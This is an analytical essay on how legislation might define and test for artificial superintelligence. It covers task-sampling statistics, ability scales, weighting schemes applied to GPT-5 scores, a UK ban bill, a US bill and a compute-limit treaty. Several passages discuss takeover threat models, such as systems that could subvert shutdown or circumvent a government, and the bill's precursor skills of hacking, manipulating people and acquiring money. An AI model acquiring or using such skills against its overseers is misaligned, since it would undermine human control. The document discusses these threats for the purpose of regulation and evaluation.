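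Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They compare it with the best result that a well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could achieve, whether that comes from one brilliant person or a team of the ideal size. Systems with a single superhuman skill, such as the Go player AlphaGo, don't qualify.

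Human performance, however, improves with better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and would finish in a tenth of the time or less.

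Ten thousand people working for ten years would put in 100,000 years of labor, about as much as a research field or a large corporation. The 2010 cutoff gives them computers and the internet, but Genewein and colleagues think the group could not build its own ASI with what was available then.

They also considered calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this partly because people could still contribute by deciding which results are worth having.

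No court could run the experiment with the 2010 technology, because experts can't forget what they have learned since then and nobody would pay 100,000 salaries to test one task. Past human work on a problem can sometimes serve as a rough substitute. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow (finite-time blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes problem) among recent achievements of AI. Mathematicians had worked on such questions for decades, so a court could reasonably call this a win over a large group of experts, though not over tens of thousands working together. There is no comparable record for negotiating a treaty or running a school.

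This standard is much higher than the one in the American bills. A system that equaled the best human expert in every profession would easily "match or exceed" human performance across most domains. Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI, so a ban that adopted their definition would not prohibit it.

### Drawing tasks at random

A law can leave its set of tasks open and still be testable if it specifies how to draw tasks instead of listing them. An official draws the tasks after the developer finishes training, so the developer can't prepare for those particular ones.

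Suppose a system wins a share $p$ of the tasks in some large population. The chance that it wins $n$ random tasks in a row is $p^n$. For $p = 0.95$ and $n = 59$, this is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

A system that wins 95 percent of tasks or fewer would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of winning all 59. If a system wins all 59, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that its true share is above 95 percent. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

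| Claim about the system's share | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 5 | 8 |
| More than 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| More than 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the population, so they hold even if it is infinite. Once someone has settled what to sample, just five straight wins would be enough to support a claim about "most tasks".

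The 95 percent doesn't mean that a system with a perfect result has a 95 percent chance of being above the line. If a regulator tested 20 systems that each won exactly 95 percent of tasks, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one got a perfect result by luck. A criminal court would presumably want a longer test and information about any earlier tests of the same system.

Errors in the other direction are more common. A system that wins 99 percent of tasks has only a 55 percent chance of winning 59 in a row. A developer who wanted to keep a product legal could also train it to fail occasionally. Allowing one failure helps a little, but a regulator would still need some way to check that the system was performing at its full ability.

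The larger limitation is that a sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. Choosing how to sample from all possible tasks amounts to weighting them, so there is no neutral method, for the same reason that there are no equal weights. A tester could feed random bits to a reference machine, which would draw environments with roughly Legg and Hutter's weights, but most of them would be trivial games. A sample from O*NET would support a claim about listed American jobs, and a sample of the requests people send to chatbots would support a claim about those requests.

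A sample of tasks can easily miss rare ones. If one task in a thousand involves something like taking over a power grid, a sample of 59 has about a 6 percent chance of including one, and a sample of 299 has about a 26 percent chance. The system could also win well over 99 percent of all tasks and fail every dangerous one, or the reverse. Very long tasks are also a problem, because a test that includes running a shop for a year takes at least a year. If the tester leaves such tasks out, the conclusion doesn't cover them.

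Once a statute had named the population of tasks, a court could make good use of sampling. An independent expert could draw the tasks in secret, and both sides could check the arithmetic. But the court could not use the results to decide whether the statute had named the right population, or extend them to kinds of tasks outside it.

### Describing tasks by what they demand

Another approach is to describe tasks on a common set of scales, so that results on one task are informative about others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. The cognitive scales partly resemble CHC, but Zhou and colleagues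 chose abilities that also make sense for machines.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+". In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

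An AI system gets a rating on the same scales. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. We can use these ratings to predict whether the system will succeed at a task that nobody listed beforehand. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the system has only reached level 2.

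The ratings also solve part of the counting problem, because padding or splitting a list of tasks doesn't change an ability rating the way it changes the percentage of tasks a system wins. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of one set of science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's score would fall below 40 percent, but its ability rating would stay at 4.3.

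Zhou and colleagues tested how well the scales predict results on 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, using 15 language models. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict success from the demand ratings, and compared it with predictors that use the question's text. The table shows how often each predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50.

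| Questions come from | Demand ratings | Word statistics | A language model trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings hold up best on unfamiliar material, which is what an open-ended definition needs. Predictions based on them are still often wrong about individual questions. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the figure on new benchmarks was only 0.71. The ratings were better for estimating how many questions a model would get right, with predicted chances of success on new benchmarks differing from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average. The method is therefore more useful for estimating a share of tasks than for deciding whether a system could do a particular dangerous task.

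The questions cover a narrow part of human activity. They are all text with a clear right answer, and Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that need long answers or have several good ones. Only about 300 questions mainly require understanding other people. No question in the set resembles persuading a minister or running a company for a year.

The top of the scale is also a problem, because few questions are at level 5 or above. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales to level 10 and beyond as systems improve. By their rule of thumb, a task at about level 11 would be too hard for anyone now alive, since there are fewer than $10^{10}$ people. That level would be an attractive legal threshold for superintelligence, but it would be as hard to calibrate as superhuman questions on an intelligence test.

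Rating 50 questions on one scale by hand took people 30 to 60 minutes, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the full set. Its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters, all of whom were co-authors. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same ratings to pick smaller sets of test questions, which would make the method cheaper for a regulator. A defense lawyer would ask why OpenAI's product had helped decide whether another company's product was illegal.

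An expert witness could use the scales to explain why a system would probably succeed at a task that no test included, and the other side could check the ratings against published rules. But the scales produce 18 numbers, so the statute would need a rule for combining them, as it would for the ten-domain profile.

The human standard behind the levels is also uncertain. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to replace the rule of thumb with estimates for the whole world's population. They take questions that a known group has answered, such as students in an international school test, and tell a language model how many people in that group got each question right. The model estimates how many people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, health and what adults forget. The best version of the method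 had low errors when checked against groups with known results. But none of those checks used a random sample of the world's population, because no such sample is available.

Romero and colleagues convert an estimated success rate $p$ into a level with the formula $-\log_B p$, where success becomes $B$ times rarer with each level. A question that 1 percent of people can answer is at level 2 if $B$ is 10, but at about level 2.9 if $B$ is 5. They estimate $B$ separately for each scale and find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. If a statute required level 5 on every scale, a new estimate of $B$ could change which systems it banned, even if the systems and the statute's wording stayed the same.

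## Defining superintelligence without a task list

Some campaigners conclude that a law shouldn't count tasks at all, because a count of job tasks or wages can miss a system that excels only at breaking into networks or manipulating officials. They mainly fear that people will lose control of AI, so they would put that risk in the definition and leave out tasks such as bookkeeping and musical judgment.

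Defining superintelligence by whether a system could overpower people has the advantage that nobody has to choose weights for different tasks, decide how finely to divide programming or estimate how many people in the world could answer a question. A company can't keep a dangerous system legal by leaving it bad at poetry, and a system that proves theorems far better than any mathematician stays legal if it can't overpower anybody. The definition also shouldn't go out of date as jobs change, since governments will presumably want to stay in charge whatever work people do.

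### The UK bill, phrase by phrase

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted such a law for the UK with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. In a speech reported in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

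The definition is in section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft. (Pinsent Masons quote the same words from the bill, except that "capabilities" has become "capability".) Each phrase does a different job:

- An "AI system" is one that can adapt its behavior in ways its developers didn't fully specify. That describes nearly all modern AI.
- "Can cause" refers to what a system is able to do. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that it had done any damage, or that it was likely to try.
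- "Serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" sets the level of harm, but the draft doesn't define it. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 already has an offense of causing or risking serious damage to national security, with a maximum sentence of life. A court applying that Act considers something a person did to a computer, though, and not what a machine might be able to do.
- "Because of its capabilities to" means that the damage must come from overcoming the authorities. An AI that wrecked the economy while the police and army carried on as normal might fall outside the definition.
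- "Neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" gives five ways of overcoming them, and any one is enough. "Circumvent" is much the easiest, since smugglers and tax evaders circumvent the government every day.
- The "relevant human authorities" are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. Parliament, the courts and the system's own developer are not on the list.

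Because the verbs are so broad, the definition relies heavily on the word "serious". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, mentions reports of AI agents carrying out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. If an agent did the same to a British ministry, it would arguably have circumvented the government, and whether it was legally a superintelligence would depend almost entirely on how much damage it could do.

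The definition doesn't compare the system with a person at any task. The closest it comes to a human comparator is the British state, which is more like the large groups of experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard than the average adult. The definition also leaves out self-improvement, self-replication and resistance to shutdown, all of which Sobel stressed in the speech.

It also does not require the system to act without human direction. Sobel also backed a proposal for an emergency power to switch off AI, and its definition is stricter about this. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that definition as covering systems that can "autonomously" compromise national security, escape human oversight *and* upend international stability.

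### The response in Parliament

The government refused to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it because it wasn't the "right approach". It was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

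The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later argued that the UK had effectively banned superintelligence, since it lacks the necessary energy and data centers and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. He said he wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". The owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer who trains on it, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

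The government rejected the emergency switch because blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Its reported objections do not concern the missing task list. The closest thing to an objection about wording came in January 2026, months before the bill, when peers heard during oral questions that the definition of superintelligence was still debated (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

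The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on November 13. It does not seem to have happened, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate planned for November 19, on a different motion, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law but doesn't guarantee any more time. According to the tracking site Parallel Parliament, bills that aren't near the top of the day's business seldom get further.

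### The American alternative and a draft treaty

The Sanders-Casar bill combines the two approaches. A system that doesn't meet the bill's "broad range of domains or tasks" condition still counts as a superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". In their summary, Sanders and Casar add that this includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. Cappelletti describes this second condition as also covering the destruction of humanity.

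Disempowering humanity is a much harder condition to meet than seriously damaging one country's security. The reference to undermining the US government may make it easier to meet, depending on whether a court reads "including" as introducing an example of disempowerment or only a possible step towards it. Either way, the second condition covers a system with uneven abilities that a count of tasks would miss. Unlike the UK bill, this bill would still ban a system that matched people at most things and threatened nobody.

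Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, take a third approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They describe superintelligence in terms of all cognitive tasks, but inspectors would never have to apply that description. The operative rule bans any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, or more than $10^{23}$ for further training of an existing model.

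Leaving tasks out is especially useful in a treaty. Two governments that distrust each other can count chips and check what they are running. They would find it much harder to agree on a fair test of intelligence, and neither would want to hand its best system to the other side for testing. (The UK bill also covers computing power, but it would make designated suppliers keep records of who uses it and wouldn't set a limit.)

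### What an inspector would have to test

Legislators can end up adding a numerical threshold to a definition by effect, as happened in British firearms law. The Firearms Act 1968 covers a "lethal" barreled weapon, and for decades courts had to decide what was lethal. In 2017, Parliament specified that a weapon counts if it can fire a missile with more than one joule of energy at the muzzle. This threshold works reasonably well because a laboratory can measure energy, and scientists have a fair idea of how much it takes to injure somebody.

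Nobody has a similar measurement for the ability to subvert a government. An inspector can't let a system try it, so they would have to choose smaller tasks that make up the feat and test those. They might check whether the system can enter a copy of a ministry's network, stay hidden for a week and persuade a volunteer playing an official to approve a payment.

The choice of steps can change the result. Suppose one inspector thinks a takeover would need five steps, and the system succeeds at each 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all five is about 8 percent. Another inspector, who thinks three of those steps would be enough, gets about 22 percent. The word "can" doesn't specify a probability, so both inspectors would have to decide whether their figure was high enough. Either might also have left out the method the system would actually use.

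The American bill would leave a new federal agency with the same problem. According to Sanders and Casar, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle for "dangerous capabilities" and supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. To find out whether a system has a capability, the agency's staff would have to test it on tasks.

The UK bill goes further and puts a short list in the statute itself. Section 5 requires the Home Secretary to specify four "precursor skills": attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Regulations can add more.

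These four headings matter more to a developer than the definition does. Under section 7, trying to bring about a "material improvement" in one of the skills counts as facilitating the development of a superintelligence, for which an individual could go to prison for life. An improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful. A prosecutor could bring that charge without showing that any superintelligence existed. Section 3 would matter most in a case about deploying or operating a superintelligence, where the prosecutor would have to show that the system was one.

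The headings also cover ordinary business. The money skill means being able to obtain funds or run a "revenue-generating activity" that brings in enough to buy services or equipment, with little or no human direction. An AI that managed an online shop well enough to pay for its own servers would seem to have it. A company that set out to build a better AI for running shops could therefore commit the main offense, although the bill was motivated by fear of a machine that overpowers the army.

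The draft also bans automated AI research, whatever the system's other abilities, but this ban still relies on a task list. Section 6 defines such research by six groups of tasks, such as generating hypotheses, designing training methods and acquiring data. The ban would apply only if AI systems did this work "to a substantial extent" and with material autonomy, so a court would again have to decide how much of the listed work a machine had done.

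### The advocates' replies

Supporters of the UK bill can answer that tests are only evidence. A law against murder doesn't list the ways to kill someone, even though prosecutors use forensic tests to prove murder. Similarly, Section 13 of the draft lets regulations set evaluation methods and thresholds but doesn't treat the results as conclusive evidence of a material improvement. A company could pass every official test and still face prosecution if its own emails showed that the system could get past the police. If the law defined superintelligence by a score, passing the tests would protect the company from prosecution.

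That difference is real, and it matters most where there is plenty of other evidence. But a murder trial starts after a death, whereas a ban on development has to work before anything has gone wrong. Unless the developer kept unusually frank records or the system has already caused an incident, the court may have almost no evidence except the tests. The people who wrote the tests would then have a large say in what the definition meant.

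A second reply is that this kind of list is much easier to use than a count of "most tasks", in which harmless tasks dilute dangerous ones. A system that passes only one of four tests, breaking into a network, scores 25 percent. Adding 96 tasks that it fails lowers its score to 1 percent. Under the UK bill, one precursor skill is enough, so the number of other tasks on the list makes no difference and the tasks need no weights.

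A list of tests can be too long. Suppose each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless system, independently of the others. Four tests would flag about 8 percent of harmless systems at least once, and 20 tests would flag about 33 percent. A regulator who kept adding tests to be safe would eventually flag many ordinary products.

Advocates could also point out that before prescribing precautions for developers, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a statement of the threats they address and how each precaution reduces them. The precautions could then at least be judged against a stated purpose, whereas there is no stated purpose for deciding how much musical judgment should count in a general intelligence score.

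However, the tests used in inspections could remain secret. Section 25 of ControlAI's draft lets an inspector operate a company's system without the company watching, forbids the company to keep details of the test, and allows the government to publish only broad conclusions. This secrecy makes it hard to train a system for the test, but an engineer might not know in advance which tasks would count. The draft also doesn't explain how a defendant could challenge the results in court.

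(The government seems to want similar powers without a ban. In October 2026 it proposed a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, as Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported.)

The UK bill removes the task list from the definition but not from the law. Section 5 contains the headings, and regulations or an inspector's files would contain the particular tasks. The bill does remove the need to add results together.

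### What a computing limit leaves to judgment

The draft treaty comes closer to avoiding a task list, because an inspector who has counted the operations in a training run doesn't need to test the finished system. But a limit on training operations doesn't measure what a system can do. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, some twenty times the limit, and GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. The treaty would therefore ban systems far short of superintelligence. Its defenders can reasonably call this a safety margin, since nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would take.

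The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If an ability takes $C$ operations to train today, and the amount needed halves every $h$ months, it comes within a limit of $L$ operations after

$$h \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)$$

months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a system that takes $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations today, 64 times the limit, would be legal to train in four years. If the amount needed fell sixfold every year, it would take about two years and four months.

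A training limit also doesn't restrict how much computing power the owner uses to run a system afterwards. Without further training, ten thousand copies working on one problem may be able to do things that a single copy can't.

The treaty is written in the expectation that algorithms will improve, so it would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. If the prohibition worked, the margin would shrink much more slowly than in these examples. But checking compliance would be harder than counting chips, because a better algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics, and officials would have to decide which research was too dangerous to allow.

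The other remedy is to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. To decide how far to lower it, officials would need to test what tasks systems trained just under the current limit can do. A company could still tell from the operation count alone whether it had broken the rule, but the limit itself would depend on which tasks the officials had chosen.

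## Whether the choice of list and weights decides the verdict

A regulator who can choose the tasks and weights without restriction can also choose the verdict. Suppose a system wins at least one task on a list and loses at least one, and the regulator wants its weighted share of tasks won to equal some figure $s$ between 0 and 1. The regulator can divide a weight of $s$ among the tasks the system wins and a weight of $1-s$ among those it loses, which makes the share exactly $s$.

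A system's weighted share of tasks won depends on the weights unless it wins or loses every task. Graded scores leave the weights slightly less room to change the result, because the total has to fall between the system's lowest and highest scores. A regulator who can't change the weights can get a similar effect by choosing the list, since leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

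The one exception is a law that requires a system to win every task on the list. As long as every task has some weight, the weights then don't affect the verdict. Only the choice of tasks does, because losing a single one keeps the system legal.

The proof assumes no limits on the regulator, who could put 99 percent of the weight on spelling. No legislature would accept that, so the more important question is how much the verdict can change under reasonable weights.

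### What a cap on the weights settles

Suppose the law says that no task may have a weight above $c$. If the system loses $k$ tasks, those tasks weigh at most $kc$ together, so

$$\text{share} \;\ge\; 1 - kc$$

If a system loses in one of ten domains and no domain can carry more than 15 percent of the weight, its share is at least 85 percent, so it passes an 80 percent threshold whichever weights the regulator picks. Whether it passes a 95 percent threshold depends on the weights, because its share could be as low as 85 percent or, if the lost domain has almost no weight, close to 100.

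Similarly, a system that wins $m$ domains can't have a share above $mc$. Together, the two limits show which results leave the regulator a choice.

| Threshold share | Domains won: never covered | Domains won: weights decide | Domains won: always covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 7 to 10 |
| At least 80 percent | 0 to 5 | 6 to 8 | 9 or 10 |
| At least 95 percent | 0 to 6 | 7 to 9 | 10 |

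Under a modest cap, therefore, the weights don't always decide the verdict. Regulators who respect the cap will all agree about a system that wins two domains, and they will all agree about one that wins ten. But a system that improves gradually will probably spend some time in the middle column, where the verdict does depend on the weights, and that is when a ban on development matters most.

Tightening the cap helps only up to a point, because with ten domains a cap below 10 percent would keep the weights from adding up to 1. If a system is to lose any one task and still reach a 95 percent threshold, no task can weigh more than 5 percent, so the list needs at least 20 tasks. A legislature could instead make every loss disqualifying by requiring each of the ten domains to weigh more than 5 percent, since a system that lost one would then score below 95 percent.

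A cap doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the list from changing the verdict. If a system wins 97 of 100 equally weighted tasks, adding three tasks that it fails lowers its share to 97/103, or about 94.2 percent, which is below a 95 percent threshold. Lowering the share to one half would take 94 such tasks, and a change that large would be noticed.

### GPT-5 with different weights

Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 show how reasonable people's choices of tasks and weights could affect the result for a real system. Each domain is worth ten points, and GPT-5's scores range from 0% of those points for long-term memory storage to 100% for mathematics and for reading and writing.

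Suppose one legislature thinks of superintelligence mainly as scholarship. It gives general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20 percent each and divides the other 40 percent equally among the remaining seven domains. GPT-5 scores 74 percent, with 58 points from the three favored domains and 16 from the rest. Another legislature worries more about an AI that can work for months in changing surroundings, so it gives memory storage, visual processing and speed 20 percent each and divides the rest equally. GPT-5 then scores 43 percent.

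Changing the list can also change the total. If memory storage and retrieval count as one domain, as in the original Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, there are nine domains and GPT-5 averages 61 percent.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics at 20% each | 41% | 74% |
| Memory storage, vision and speed at 20% each | 20% | 43% |
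| Nine equal domains, with one for long-term memory | 28% | 61% |

GPT-5 gets more than half of the weighted total under three of these schemes and less than half under the fourth. Moving only seven points of weight from mathematics to memory storage, so that mathematics counts for 3 percent and memory storage for 17, lowers GPT-5's score from 57 percent to exactly 50.

The choice of weights matters much less here if the threshold is higher. To get GPT-5 to 95 percent, a regulator would have to put at least half of the total weight on the only two domains where it got full marks (mathematics, and reading and writing). Hardly anyone would defend that. No set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain.

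A court could address this sensitivity to weights by requiring a result to hold across a range of them. If each domain may weigh from 5 to 15 percent, GPT-5's total could range from 43.5 to 70.5 percent. A prosecutor who had to show that a system passed under every permitted set of weights would lose a case about GPT-5 under a "most" rule. This requirement would protect engineers from an arbitrary choice of weights, but more systems would fall outside the ban.

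### Averages that penalize weaknesses

In all of these totals, GPT-5's mathematics score makes up for its missing memory. If the law used the lowest score instead, GPT-5 would get 0 under every set of weights.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses rules between these extremes. They belong to a family called generalized means, which combine $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

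The number $p$ controls how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another:

- With $p = 1$, the formula is the ordinary average, which is 50.
- As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30.
- With $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, which is 18.
- As $p$ falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

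The paper's main score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent. (The calculation starts from the slightly higher published total of 58 for GPT-5.)

There is a good argument for a rule like this, because abilities depend on one another. A system that can't retain anything may be unable to finish a long project however well it reasons, and averaging hides that bottleneck. The paper also points out that the best version of GPT-5 got about 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak support, because GPT-5 scored very high on many other tests.

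The main score of 24 percent also depends on how the paper handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of 16 percent. A floor of one thousandth would give 31 percent and a floor of one billionth would give 8 percent, though nobody could tell the three floors apart by testing GPT-5's memory. A floor of one hundredth would raise the main score to about 36 percent.

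Small improvements can have large effects for the same reason. The paper describes a hypothetical model that scores 30 percent for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. The ordinary average rises only from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to 55. If a law used the geometric mean with a threshold of 50 percent, a developer could make a lawful model illegal by giving it mediocre memory storage.

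A strict average suits someone who wants to stop companies from announcing AGI too early. It is less clearly suited to a ban, because the danger may come from what a system does best. The same formula favors high scores when $p$ is above 1. With $p = 2$, GPT-5's ten scores average about 65 percent, and as $p$ grows without limit, the result approaches its highest score, 100. Changing $p$ alone can therefore move GPT-5's result from 0 to 100, even though every domain keeps equal weight.

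### Weighting abilities by what depends on them

Both the cap and the range of weights treat the weights as a matter of opinion. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks evidence can narrow them down, and would give more weight to abilities that many others depend on. It seems wrong, for example, to give speed and memory storage the same weight, because a slow system can still learn over time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

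The ideal evidence would be an experiment. Researchers would weaken one ability in an AI system, measure how much the others suffered, and set the weights accordingly. Until they can do this, Reynolds suggests mixing two substitutes:

$$w_i = \lambda\, g_i + (1-\lambda)\, u_i$$

Here $g_i$ reflects how strongly ability $i$ is related to general intelligence in people, and $u_i$ is a judgment about how many other abilities depend on it. The $g_i$ values add up to 1, as do the $u_i$ values. Reynolds would vary $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and report the resulting range of scores alongside the equally weighted score.

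An illustrative set of weights gives 14 percent to reasoning, 13 percent each to knowledge and mathematics, 12 percent each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8 percent each to visual and auditory processing, 7 percent each to memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6 percent to speed. GPT-5 scores about 64 percent with these weights, seven points more than with equal weights. The proposal was a response to the problem that equal weights score a system with no memory too generously, but its example gives memory storage less weight than Hendrycks and colleagues did.

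Reynolds calls the numbers defeasible, and a different research team could easily give memory more weight. The example still shows why it is awkward to borrow weights from human psychology. Nearly everyone can store new memories to some extent, so correlations among people may be weak evidence about what happens to a mind that can't store any.

The reported range can also make the result look more certain than it is. If the human data alone give a score of 65 and the judgments about dependence give 45, varying $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the total only from 57 to 63. The totals could differ much more between people who disagree about the judgments themselves.

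Reynolds doesn't want a law to rely on a single score. The strictest of three proposed categories would require a weighted score above 90 percent and a stability score above 0.9. The stability score is the geometric mean of three results: how well the system's profile holds up when conditions change, how much new material it remembers after one, three and seven days, and how well it corrects its mistakes. One low result pulls the score down, so results of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give about 0.54.

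This would make it hard for a company to pass off a brittle system as generally intelligent. But under a ban, a company would want to score low. Each extra requirement would give it another way to stay legal, such as wiping the system's memory every evening.

### How closely AI test scores move together

The problem may be smaller than these examples suggest. If AI systems that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, the same systems will rank as the most capable under many different lists.

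In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 12 benchmarks and 591 language models and found that models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and a single general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement, not intelligence, because the tests mostly reflected acquired knowledge.

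A correlation of 0.73 is high enough to make quite different lists agree. Suppose two regulators each choose $m$ tests, with no test in common, and every pair of tests has a correlation of $r$. If all scores have the same spread, the correlation between the two regulators' totals is

$$\frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If two regulators each average six tests, with no test in common, and the tests correlate with one another at $r = 0.73$, the two averages correlate at 0.94. The regulators would therefore rank AI systems in almost the same order.

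Newer analyses have similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor explains 75 percent of the variation in scores. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 percent, and there are signs of two smaller ones. In human test scores, one factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

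Even if the general factor explains 75 percent of the variation in scores, its prediction of a model's score can still be well off. The typical error is half as large as models' typical difference from the average, because the square root of the remaining 0.25 is 0.5. On a test where models typically differ from the average by 20 points, the prediction would typically be off by about 10.

The correlations may also not last. Much of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at everything. Krakauer therefore divided models by release date and looked at four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. One factor explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. But a court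 would be judging the newest systems, for which the evidence that the tests agree is weakest.

The benchmarks are also similar, mostly asking for short answers about facts, mathematics, science and code. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong general factor as partly a defect of the tests, because such a factor suggests that many of them measure the same thing. GPT-5 could score zero for memory storage despite the high correlations between benchmarks, because most of them don't test whether a model remembers last week's conversation.

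### Why the same ranking can give different verdicts

A ban depends on whether a system has crossed a threshold, and high correlations between task lists are much less helpful for deciding that than for ranking systems. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 percent on an easy list of tasks and 10, 30 and 50 percent on a hard one. The scores on the two lists correlate perfectly, but a threshold of 80 percent covers the best model on the first list and no model on the second.

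Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, have a model that makes it possible to separate ability from difficulty. They took 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and placed the models and the benchmarks on one scale. The expected score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the same curve that test makers use for single questions, applied to whole benchmarks.

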